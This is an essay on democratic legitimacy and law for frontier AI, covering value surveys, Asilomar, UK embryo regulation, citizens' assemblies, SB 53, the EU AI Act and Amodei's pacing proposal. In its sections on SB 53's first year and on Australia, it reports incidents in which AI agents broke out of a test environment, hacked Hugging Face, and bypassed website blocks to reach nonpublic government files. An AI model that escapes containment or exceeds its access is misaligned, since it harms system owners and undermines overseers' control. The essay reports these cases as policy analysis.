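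The ranking is too severe if read strictly. A law may take years, and in the meantime a company should still test its models before releasing them, even while it helps legislators. *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn* takes this combined approach, pairing binding law with reform of how organisations make decisions. The harder problem is that companies that help write a law can also weaken it, as Metzinger found when industry representatives had the phrase "red lines" removed from the European guidelines. Companies could reduce that danger by giving their evidence in public and leaving the drafting to others.

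### Developers' values and the public's

If developers wanted what everyone else wants, letting them decide might do little harm, whether or not they had the right. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) tested whether priorities differ by surveying three groups of Americans: a sample of 743 people matched to the census, 755 crowdworkers (who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data) and 175 people who worked on AI. After they removed inattentive respondents, 516, 607 and 140 remained.

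Each person picked the five most important of 12 values. In the representative sample, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. The practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. They also rated most values less important when they considered particular systems, such as one that diagnoses patients or one that screens loan applicants.

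Jakesch and colleagues then asked which value developers should put first when two conflict. All three groups preferred privacy to performance. The representative sample split almost evenly between fairness and performance, while the practitioners leaned towards fairness. About 52% of the practitioners described themselves as liberal-leaning, compared with 26% of the representative sample, and this political difference explained roughly 27% of their disagreement about fairness. The shortage of women and Black people among the practitioners explained about 15% of their lower ratings overall, so more diverse hiring might narrow the gap in ratings but would probably not close it.

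The size of the gap is uncertain because practitioners who volunteer for a survey on responsible AI may care more about fairness than their colleagues do. Of the 175 practitioners, 156 answered an open call on Twitter and the other 19 came from mailing lists at one large technology company.

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) found a different kind of gap in a larger survey. In 2024, the researchers questioned 5,410 American adults and 1,013 people who had written for or spoken at AI conferences.

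| View | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| I want more control over how AI is used in my life | 57% | 55% |
| I worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | About 60% |

The public remains pessimistic about AI. In June 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 adults for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), and about half expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and at forming meaningful relationships.

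Most of these answers are predictions, and one side may be mistaken. For example, 62% of the experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, and the number of drivers will eventually show who was right. On personal benefit, however, both groups could be right, because experts may gain from AI while many other people lose. The first premise describes this sort of conflict. Experts' views may also depend on their employers. Six in ten experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

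The surveys undermine the assumption that developers can rely on their own intuitions to choose what the public would have chosen. They don't show whose values are better. Jakesch and colleagues warn against inferring what developers ought to do from what respondents said they should do. The practitioners' concern for fairness might be wiser than the public's divided view. But the argument from mandate doesn't depend on the developers being wrong, just as a patient's right to refuse surgery doesn't require the surgeon to have made a mistake.

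### Asilomar, where scientists set the terms

Biologists faced the same question in the 1970s and answered it in two ways. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that could cause tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. This was early recombinant DNA work, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Berg dropped the experiment after a colleague telephoned to object. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists called for a voluntary pause on two types of work. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes these as giving bacteria resistance genes they did not already have, and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria copy. Scientists everywhere observed the pause, although many disliked it.

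In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, California, to decide whether to end the voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) describes them as mostly American scientists, with some representatives of companies and government agencies and 16 journalists. A few lawyers also attended. According to Michigan Public (2025), they warned that if the scientists didn't take the lead, less well-informed and less sympathetic people would step in.

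Cobb (2025) explains in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Berg seems to have chosen the Asilomar participants largely by himself. No one came from Science for the People, a left-wing group critical of genetic engineering. One member thought a lone critic among 150 people would be "a set-up". The group sent a document instead. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, said most people read it and threw it away. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons, wasn't there either.

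Meselson's absence mattered because the organisers had ruled out discussion of weapons. David Baltimore told the opening session that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, but that the meeting was not designed to address this. The Soviet Union had already begun a secret weapons programme using recombinant DNA. The South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), retelling Cobb's account, adds that three Soviet scientists attended and hid their links to their country's weapons work. One of the organisers also knew, but did not disclose, that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had applied for a patent on the central technique. The patent later earned about $255 million.

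The meeting also left out the ethics of altering plants, animals and people. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) says this was deliberate, partly for lack of time and partly because such uses were still speculative. Some members of the public disagreed. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* quotes a letter sent to Berg that month by Kenneth Quade of Pembine, Wisconsin, who reminded him that scientists themselves had urged the public to start discussing the moral and political implications.

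The scientists did well on the question they did address. They recommended that the work resume under strict rules, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of it in the United States, issued guidelines in July 1976. These matched precautions to risk, from ordinary laboratory practice at the lowest level to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out at the highest. The NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, and it relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated. Twenty years later, after millions of experiments, Berg and Singer reported no documented hazard to public health.

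That record shows that specialists can write sensible safety rules when a public funder enforces them. It is weaker evidence that the rules would have contained a real danger, since most of the organisms turned out to be harmless. It also can't justify the molecular biologists' choice of agenda. Whether to pursue a technology that had military uses or might change human heredity was a separate question from laboratory containment, and they had no special right to postpone it.

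### The Warnock committee and the fertility authority

After the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in 1978, the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on fertility treatment and embryo research. Most of its members were outsiders to the science, though they included doctors and a biologist as well as a theologian. Hammond Browning (2015), in *Ethics, embryos and evidence*, calls it the first committee of its kind and examines the outside submissions on which it based its conclusions.

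The committee's 1984 report found IVF and embryo research ethically acceptable under strict controls. It recommended that researchers work on embryos only under licence and only up to the 14th day after fertilisation. A new statutory body with "substantial lay representation" would grant the licences (Hansard, 1984). Three members opposed all research on embryos.

A committee that ministers appoint has no mandate of its own, and Parliament at first disagreed with Warnock's committee. In February 1985, MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research, which failed only because it ran out of time. The Medical Research Council and the doctors' professional body then set up a voluntary licensing authority, according to Hansard (1985), so Britain had a period of self-regulation too. In April 1990, after five more years of public argument, MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow the research,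 and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 ended self-regulation. The 14-day limit gave worried legislators a definite point at which research became a crime. In an interview reposted by BioEdge, Warnock called the limit "the only reason it managed to get through Parliament".

The UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority and made it an offence to create or keep an embryo outside the body without a licence. Members of the authority serve terms of no more than three years at a time. The chair can't be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and people from those fields must make up fewer than half of the other members. Specialists can therefore explain the science to their colleagues but can't outvote them.

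Cave (2023), in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*, notes that the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority has survived several proposals to abolish or merge it. This is evidence that the arrangement is politically durable, though the reasoning behind it could still be poor. The Progress Educational Trust's *Is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority fit for purpose* objects that the authority's main purpose is to protect the special status of the embryo, and cites witnesses who thought it hypocritical to profess respect for something you were going to destroy. Warnock came to share that view. Parliament's approval didn't answer this objection, but it meant critics could raise it with Parliament.

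### Mitochondrial donation from laboratory to clinic

The authority's handling of mitochondrial donation shows how the system divides the work. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry 37 genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. To prevent a mother from passing on these faults, a clinic can remove the nucleus from a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria and replace it with the parents' main genetic material. The child has DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her children.

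1. **Scientific review.** At the government's request, the HFEA convened an expert panel, which reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014. It found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe but asked for more experiments.
2. **Public consultation.** In 2012 the HFEA held workshops and open meetings, commissioned a representative survey and published a questionnaire that anyone could answer. It advised ministers in 2013 that the public broadly supported the treatment, provided it was safe enough.
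3. **Parliamentary vote.** An amendment of 2008 allowed ministers to permit the technique only with the consent of both Houses. In February 2015, the Commons approved it by 382 votes to 128 and the Lords by 280 to 48.
4. **Licences.** After a fourth scientific review, the HFEA licensed a clinic in Newcastle in March 2017. The clinic must also get approval for each patient, and a committee checks that the risk of serious disease justifies the treatment.

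In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported the first eight births. In a lecture published by the HFEA, Frank Dobson, a former health secretary, described this history up to the first licence and said the British system had become "the envy of scientists and clinicians in many other countries".

At each step, people answered a question they were suited to answer. Scientists chose the laboratory tests, and MPs decided whether anyone should alter what a child inherits. The consultation was the least reliable step because the authority's conclusion depended partly on which group it gave more weight. People who chose to fill in the open questionnaire were more hostile than the survey's respondents and the workshop participants. The survey was the better guide to public opinion, but an agency that wanted a particular answer could give more weight to whichever group supported it.

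The process was also slow. Six years passed between the first review and the first licence. By one estimate, about 150 British births a year were to women at risk of passing on these diseases. Frontier AI developers now replace their models within weeks or months, so a regulator could not repeat all four steps for each one, but it could repeat the last step often if legislators had already settled the general question.

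The US Congress made the opposite decision. Since late 2015 it has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, which blocks mitochondrial donation in the United States. The argument from mandate supports both legislatures' right to decide, but it doesn't show which of them decided well.

### How a citizens' assembly works

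A government learns little from an election about what voters think of one technology, because each voter casts a single vote on everything from taxes to schools. A citizens' assembly is meant to show what ordinary people would think if they had time to study the matter. The organisers might post 10,000 invitations to random addresses and receive 400 acceptances. A computer then draws 60 of the 400 so that the group matches the population in age, sex, education and region. This selection can't correct for every difference, since the 4% who accept are probably more interested in public affairs than the 96% who don't. Members are usually paid, which helps people who would otherwise lose wages.

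The members spend the first sessions questioning experts and campaigners from different sides. They then debate in small groups guided by trained facilitators, draft recommendations and vote on them. Whoever writes the question and picks the witnesses has a lot of influence, as Asilomar's organisers did, so careful organisers share those jobs with people who hold opposing views.

In 2019, British health researchers and the country's data protection regulator ran two citizens' juries on AI, in Manchester and Coventry. Each had 18 members, selected from applicants to reflect the population, and lasted five days. The jurors had to choose between systems that were more accurate and systems that could better explain their decisions. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, they preferred accuracy because it could save lives. For recruitment and criminal justice, they valued an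 explanation at least as highly as accuracy, partly because it would help people notice bias or do better next time. This considered judgement about values is more useful to a regulator than a survey showing that people like both accuracy and explanations.

The regulator used the juries' work in guidance on explaining AI decisions, which it published in 2020 with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Under the guidance, organisations should fit their explanations to the setting. But the guidance was not binding, and no minister had to reply to the jurors.

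A larger panel had less visible influence. In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, it convened 60 residents over three weekends to say what they wanted from AI in Europe. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March, before the panel had finished. Assemblies can achieve more when a decision is due to follow. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended relaxing the country's constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee then considered the recommendation, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum in 2018.

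### Himmelreich's case against wider participation

Some advocates want the public to take part in far more decisions, including how companies design and use each system. Himmelreich (2022) gives five objections in *Against “Democratizing AI”*. First, the demand for wider participation is poorly justified, because it doesn't respond to any real need to make these decisions legitimate. Second, wider participation duplicates existing institutions. Third, it takes a great deal of time and money, which leads to new injustices. Fourth, it is morally short-sighted and causes the public to overlook problems. Fifth, it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it.

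The two juries of 2019 illustrate the objection about resources. They took 180 days of jurors' time to consider one question, and a technology company makes thousands of design decisions a year. If the public had to consider all of them, most of those taking part would be retired people and paid campaigners, while a parent with two jobs would have little say. Participation on that scale could represent the public less well than an elected legislature does.

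These objections weaken the argument from public mandate much less, because it requires only a process that is accountable to the people affected. Himmelreich himself proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. The British fertility authority fits that proposal fairly well, since a lay majority applies rules that Parliament made. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to the sceptics more generally in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, which describes eight arguments against democratising AI as plausible at first glance but mistaken. The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest if assemblies advise on a few large questions and elected institutions decide them.

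### Four objections to democratic control

A representative system needs some representatives who have time to learn about AI, but it doesn't need every voter to be an expert. Few people have much reason to study AI before voting, because one vote in millions rarely changes an election. In McClain and colleagues' survey, between 13% and 26% of the public were unsure how AI would affect particular jobs. Representatives who have the time can learn a lot. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the recombinant DNA research planned at Harvard and asked a board of local residents to look into it. None of them worked in the field. After months of hearings, they reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists, recommending that the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few extra safeguards. The council made this the law in the city in 1977, with better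 authority than the scientists had to impose it on residents.

Frontier AI is harder for legislators because experts disagree about the facts. Legislators can't ask how dangerous a model is and then decide whether to accept the danger, but they can decide how much evidence of safety a developer must provide while the danger remains uncertain. That choice is largely about values, and leaving it to the developer would not remove the uncertainty.

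**Majorities may wrong minorities.** Suppose a town of 1,000 people votes on face-recognition cameras. For 900 residents, the cameras are worth $10 a year each in reduced theft. The other 100 belong to a group that the software often misidentifies, and each would pay $200 a year to avoid being stopped by the police. The cameras win by 900 votes to 100, although they do $20,000 of harm a year for $9,000 of benefit. In a much worse example from history, more than 30 American states passed laws for the compulsory sterilisation of people they considered unfit, and doctors sterilised over 60,000 people under them. The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in 1927.

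This is a strong reason to limit what majorities can do, through constitutional rights, equality laws and courts willing to enforce them, but it isn't a reason to prefer experts or companies. At a 1962 conference of eminent scientists, Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, suggested that it would be possible to put a sterilising drug in everybody's food and give the antidote only to people with a licence to have children. Cobb finds no sign that he was joking. A camera company would be no better placed to protect the 100 residents, who aren't its customers. As a modest concession to the people who were outvoted, the British fertility law gave anyone with a conscientious objection the right not to take part in the treatments.

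**National bodies can't represent users abroad.** An American decision about chatbots affects people in Nairobi who have no vote in American elections. If everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, no national legislature is good enough, and a worldwide vote is impractical. Jakesch and colleagues expect that surveys outside the West would show even sharper disagreements about values. Each country can at least set rules for the products sold to its own residents, though a company may leave a small country rather than comply. Treaties and seats for foreign governments on standards bodies would help a little. National rules do less about risks that cross borders, such as a stolen model or an engineered disease. The argument from mandate is weakest for people abroad, but a company's board represents Kenyans even less than the US Congress does, because Kenya's government can at least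 negotiate with Washington on their behalf.

**Elected governments can be worse than companies.** A government can imprison people, and it is much harder to leave a country than to cancel a subscription. Elected leaders may also want AI for surveillance, or may press a regulator to favour their allies. On Ferretti's account, what companies owe changes when a government is unjust or ineffective. A company that refuses to help a government spy on its critics may be protecting democracy, even though voters chose that government. This is a stronger reason for a company to refuse a particular order than to run the whole system of rules, since voters can eventually remove a bad government but have no vote on a company's board. A government that voters can't remove has no claim to authority based on a public mandate.

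## How laws turn public values into duties

When Britain's Parliament decided to limit embryo research, it could give laboratories a clear duty to stop by the 14th day. Legislators who decide that AI models must not help people make chemical weapons have no similar number to put in the law. Engineers still need to know what the law requires, and officials need a way to recognise a breach.

### Three ways to write the same rule

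A chatbot might coach someone with a basic science degree through making a nerve agent. To reduce that risk, a law can require developers to use specific safeguards, ensure the model meets a set level of safety, or plan their own safeguards and follow the plan. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, who study regulation, distinguished these three approaches in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003).

| What the law prescribes | A rule about nerve agents | What the regulator must know |
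|---|---|---|
| The method | Remove listed papers from the training data and screen every chemistry question with a filter of a set design | Which safeguards work, for every company's models, until the next revision of the rule |
| The result | In a supervised trial, volunteers who use the model must plan the synthesis no better than volunteers with a search engine | How to measure the danger, and how much of it is acceptable |
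| The planning | Write down how you test for this danger and what you will do about it, publish the plan and follow it | What a serious plan looks like, and whether the company kept to it |

A rule that requires a particular safeguard, such as a filter, is the easiest kind to enforce because an inspector only has to check whether the safeguard is running. But the rule goes out of date, and a company that invents a better safeguard still has to install the old one.

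A rule that specifies results lets engineers choose the safeguards, but it needs a test that people trust. Even the companies don't have one yet, and ambiguous test results were among Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its safety policy. Officials can't rely on counting attacks either, because the rule would then work only after several nerve agent attacks, which is too late.

Coglianese and Lazer thought planning rules made most sense where regulators can't easily measure the result and companies differ too much for one method to suit them all. American seafood processors have worked under such a rule since the 1990s. Each one identifies the steps at which its fish could become dangerous, sets limits for them (a maximum temperature, for example) and keeps records for inspectors. Frontier AI meets both conditions, and its methods change much faster than those of seafood processing. *Regulating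 the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that detailed rules would fall behind the technology, so legislators should start by requiring transparency. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* adds that disclosure leaves companies room to experiment and lets legislators respond to demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. Waiting for a demonstrated risk is reasonable when harms start small, but not when the first incident could be a nerve agent attack.

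### SB 53 as a company meets it

California's SB 53 is mainly a planning rule. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

1. It must already have a safety framework on its website. The framework has to explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The company must follow the framework and review it every year.
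2. By the day of release, it must publish a transparency report. This summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders took part.
3. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.
4. If it discovers a "critical safety incident", it has 15 days to tell the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.
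5. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

A smaller frontier developer has to report incidents and publish a basic description of its model, but doesn't need a framework. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the ban doesn't cover reasonable statements made in good faith. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details if they say what kind of information they removed and why.

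The legislature expressed its own value judgements mostly in its definition of catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if the model could contribute materially, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Information that the public can already find elsewhere in much the same form doesn't count.

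The nerve agent clearly belongs on this list. But the law doesn't set a likelihood of attack above which the company must hold the model back, or a minimum strength for the filter. According to the California Assembly's committee analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risk. The state chose which catastrophes companies must consider but let each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

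### What the first year showed

The first serious case for the reporting duty came in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The state said that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A hack that hurts nobody can therefore fall outside all four, even if it is the kind of warning a regulator would want.

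Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which the company had originally opposed. The state's attorney general opened an investigation anyway, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) reviewed SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace a year after it passed. They see the law chiefly as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public unprotected. SB 53 addresses this problem with the approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them,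 and government bodies check the claims.

The review suggests that California has done better at trusting AI companies than at checking what they say. Singer and colleagues want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want it to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates building better AI. Some basic choices were still open after a year, including how detailed a framework has to be and how officials should sort incident reports.

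Outsiders can't yet judge the first year from official figures. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027. If that summary shows few incidents, the reason may only be that the law defines them narrowly.

Governor Gavin Newsom has already concluded that the law should be expanded. A report that his administration released in November recommends that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under its recommendations, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the proposal for competing private regulators, was one of four outside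 experts who advised on the report. The legislature has yet to act on the recommendations. For now, California has no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, closely follows SB 53, with two differences that matter to companies. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and it creates an office for frontier AI inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers. Illinois has since enacted SB 315, which also relies on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus on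 published frameworks.

### The European Union's duties and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act covers smaller models than California's law does. Every company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe must keep technical documentation, tell the businesses that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must also test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission.

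The duty to reduce risks is the important difference from SB 53. Under the Californian law, a company whose framework promises only a weak filter against questions about nerve agents keeps its promise by installing that filter. The Commission could still find that the company had not reduced the risk enough.

The Code of Practice explains what counts as "enough". The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and about a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups commented on successive versions before the Code appeared in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security turns the Act's short phrases into procedures. A company has to write a framework, set and justify the levels of risk it will accept, and give the Commission a report on each model before releasing it. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five days. California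 makes frameworks public, whereas under the Code the full documents go to the regulator and the public may see only a summary. Officials can therefore read material that a company would not publish, but outside researchers have less material to criticise.

Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can use it to show that it is meeting the Act's duties, and the Commission has promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties and must show another way that it meets them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

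In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable in Europe, although California's law did not cover it, but warns that future incidents may not be reportable. Both laws define an incident mostly by the damage it has done, so they may not cover near misses.

Technical standards are meant to replace the Code. Two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, write most European standards in committees where company employees usually hold many of the seats. A company that follows a standard accepted by the Commission is presumed to have met the legal duties that standard covers. The associations began with "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment and court software, and missed their original 2025 deadline.

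Some of what the standards committees decide isn't technical. The EU AI Act requires the remaining risk in a high-risk system to be "acceptable", and a committee that decides how to judge this is making a value judgment. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the real rule-making would happen in these committees, where consumer and civil rights groups have little presence. The Commission can refuse to accept a standard, so the arrangement resembles FINRA's, in which industry drafts the rules and a public agency approves them. It works as a democratic check only if the agency has the staff to notice when a technical clause settles a political question.

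### Australia's six duties

Australia's plan of November 2026 followed an incident of its own. In June an OpenAI model that was researching public spending on medicines got around blocks on a government website and reached nonpublic files in the country's Medicare statistics service. The government says that it obtained no personal details. EconoTimes lists the duties that frontier companies would have:

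- keep security controls in place during development and deployment
- take responsibility for managing serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluations
- report incidents quickly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- comply with updated standards as the technology changes

The second and last of these go beyond SB 53. A duty to meet updated standards would let officials start with planning rules and add a required result later, such as a minimum strength for weapons filters, once someone has a test good enough to support it. How much this is worth will depend on the details, and the government has published neither a draft law nor an estimate of compliance costs. A separate review of the Medicare incident recommended that the government consider deadlines for reporting AI incidents and a criminal offence of "failure to prevent" one.

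### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei has the most demanding plan of any company's chief executive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines his five-part proposal for an American law covering companies at or near the frontier. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Amodei wants such a law because a single unsafe company could endanger the public even if all the others operated safely.

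Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they released it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes this limit as a set of capability thresholds that would stop a company from training or deploying a model whose safety and security had not kept up.

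In the nerve agent case, Amodei's plan would move the decisive judgement out of the company. Under SB 53, a developer whose model does badly on the company's own weapons test consults its own framework. The plan would add a test run by someone else and let an official forbid the release. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions so that they don't become arbitrary or secret.

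The waiting period is an unusually simple rule about methods. Parekh reports that Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days in law, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. During Anthropic's own wait, staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. They can presumably also keep working with the previous model, so the real delay is shorter than the wait. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research, and the next model would take 120 days to build with its help, or 240 days at the old speed. In a 90-day wait, researchers using the old model finish 90 of those 240 days of work. The remaining 150 take 75 days with the new model, for a total of 165 days. A 90-day wait therefore delays the next model by 45 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by seven.

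If the new model made research ten times faster, the same 90-day wait would delay development by 81 days. The rule therefore slows development most when the jump in ability is largest, which is when outsiders most need time to examine the model. Anyone with access to a company's computer records could fairly easily check whether it had waited. Deciding which models are "significantly" more capable than earlier ones would be harder, and companies would have a strong reason to describe a large improvement as several small ones.

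In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race. The suspicion is fair, since the leader may gain from rules that make catching up expensive. It applies more to compulsory testing, which costs a small developer proportionately more than a large one. A wait that applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's does, would mostly hold back whoever was in front. Congress can also adopt a useful rule without trusting the person who suggested it.

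Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can add to, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University, quoted by Stanton, expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation that Congress passes.

### Do these laws only ratify what companies already do?

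SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and follow a kind of document that Anthropic invented in 2023 and several rivals had already adopted. The legislature acknowledged this in the law's findings. Critics can reasonably say that it wrote self-regulation into law. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly.

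In California, a company that breaks a published promise now breaks the law. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control. The accusation is unproven. But when xAI missed its own deadline for a framework in 2025, critics could only complain, whereas California's attorney general can take OpenAI to court.

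The law also binds companies that would otherwise promise nothing. Several signatories of the Seoul commitments never produced the framework they had promised by the deadline. SB 53 requires the large developers it covers to produce one, and they can't opt out of the law as they could resign from an industry body.

Some evidence on chemical pollution suggests that compulsory planning works better than voluntary planning. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) compared factories in American states that required pollution prevention plans with factories in states that did not. These laws let each factory choose its own goals, as Responsible Care did, but factories under them still cut their toxic releases by more. The advantage lasted only about six years. States that pass such laws may also pressure polluters in other ways, so the laws may not explain the whole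 difference.

However, making promises enforceable rewards companies for promising less. Suppose company A's framework says that its filter will block at least 99% of a fixed set of questions about nerve agents, and company B's says that it will take appropriate precautions. If A's filter blocks 98% and B's blocks 80%, A has broken the law and B probably hasn't. This gives A a reason to weaken its promise at the next annual review. A company can also abandon a promise by publishing the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

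No one routinely checks whether companies comply with SB 53. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

SB 53 therefore goes beyond ratifying self-regulation, but mainly by requiring more of the companies that were doing least. It does little to raise the leaders' standard, which may be too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate for the risks ahead. If he is right, a law that brought every developer up to Anthropic's level would still leave the public in danger. A minimum standard for all frameworks would be a fairly simple remedy for vague promises. Europe's duty to reduce risks, the last of Australia's six duties and Newsom's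 baseline standards are all steps toward such a standard.

### Harms that these laws leave to other laws

Some serious harms are not catastrophes under SB 53. If a chatbot's faulty financial advice cost ten million people $200 each, they would lose $2 billion in total, but the law would not count this as a catastrophe because the losses would come from millions of separate conversations and involve no weapon, crime or escape by the model. The law also doesn't cover the court software that wrongly flags more people in one group than in another, however many people stay in jail because of it.

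California deals with some of these harms in other laws. The Governor of California lists state laws on children and companion chatbots, privacy, deepfakes, fraud, workers and the government's own use of AI. The European Union covers more in a single act, which bans a few practices such as social scoring and sets duties on data quality, accuracy and human oversight for high-risk systems, including software that helps judges. Separate laws make sense because expertise in nerve agents doesn't help with regulating hiring. But they leave gaps, since a company can comply with every frontier safety law and still sell a product that makes its users lonely or puts them out of work.

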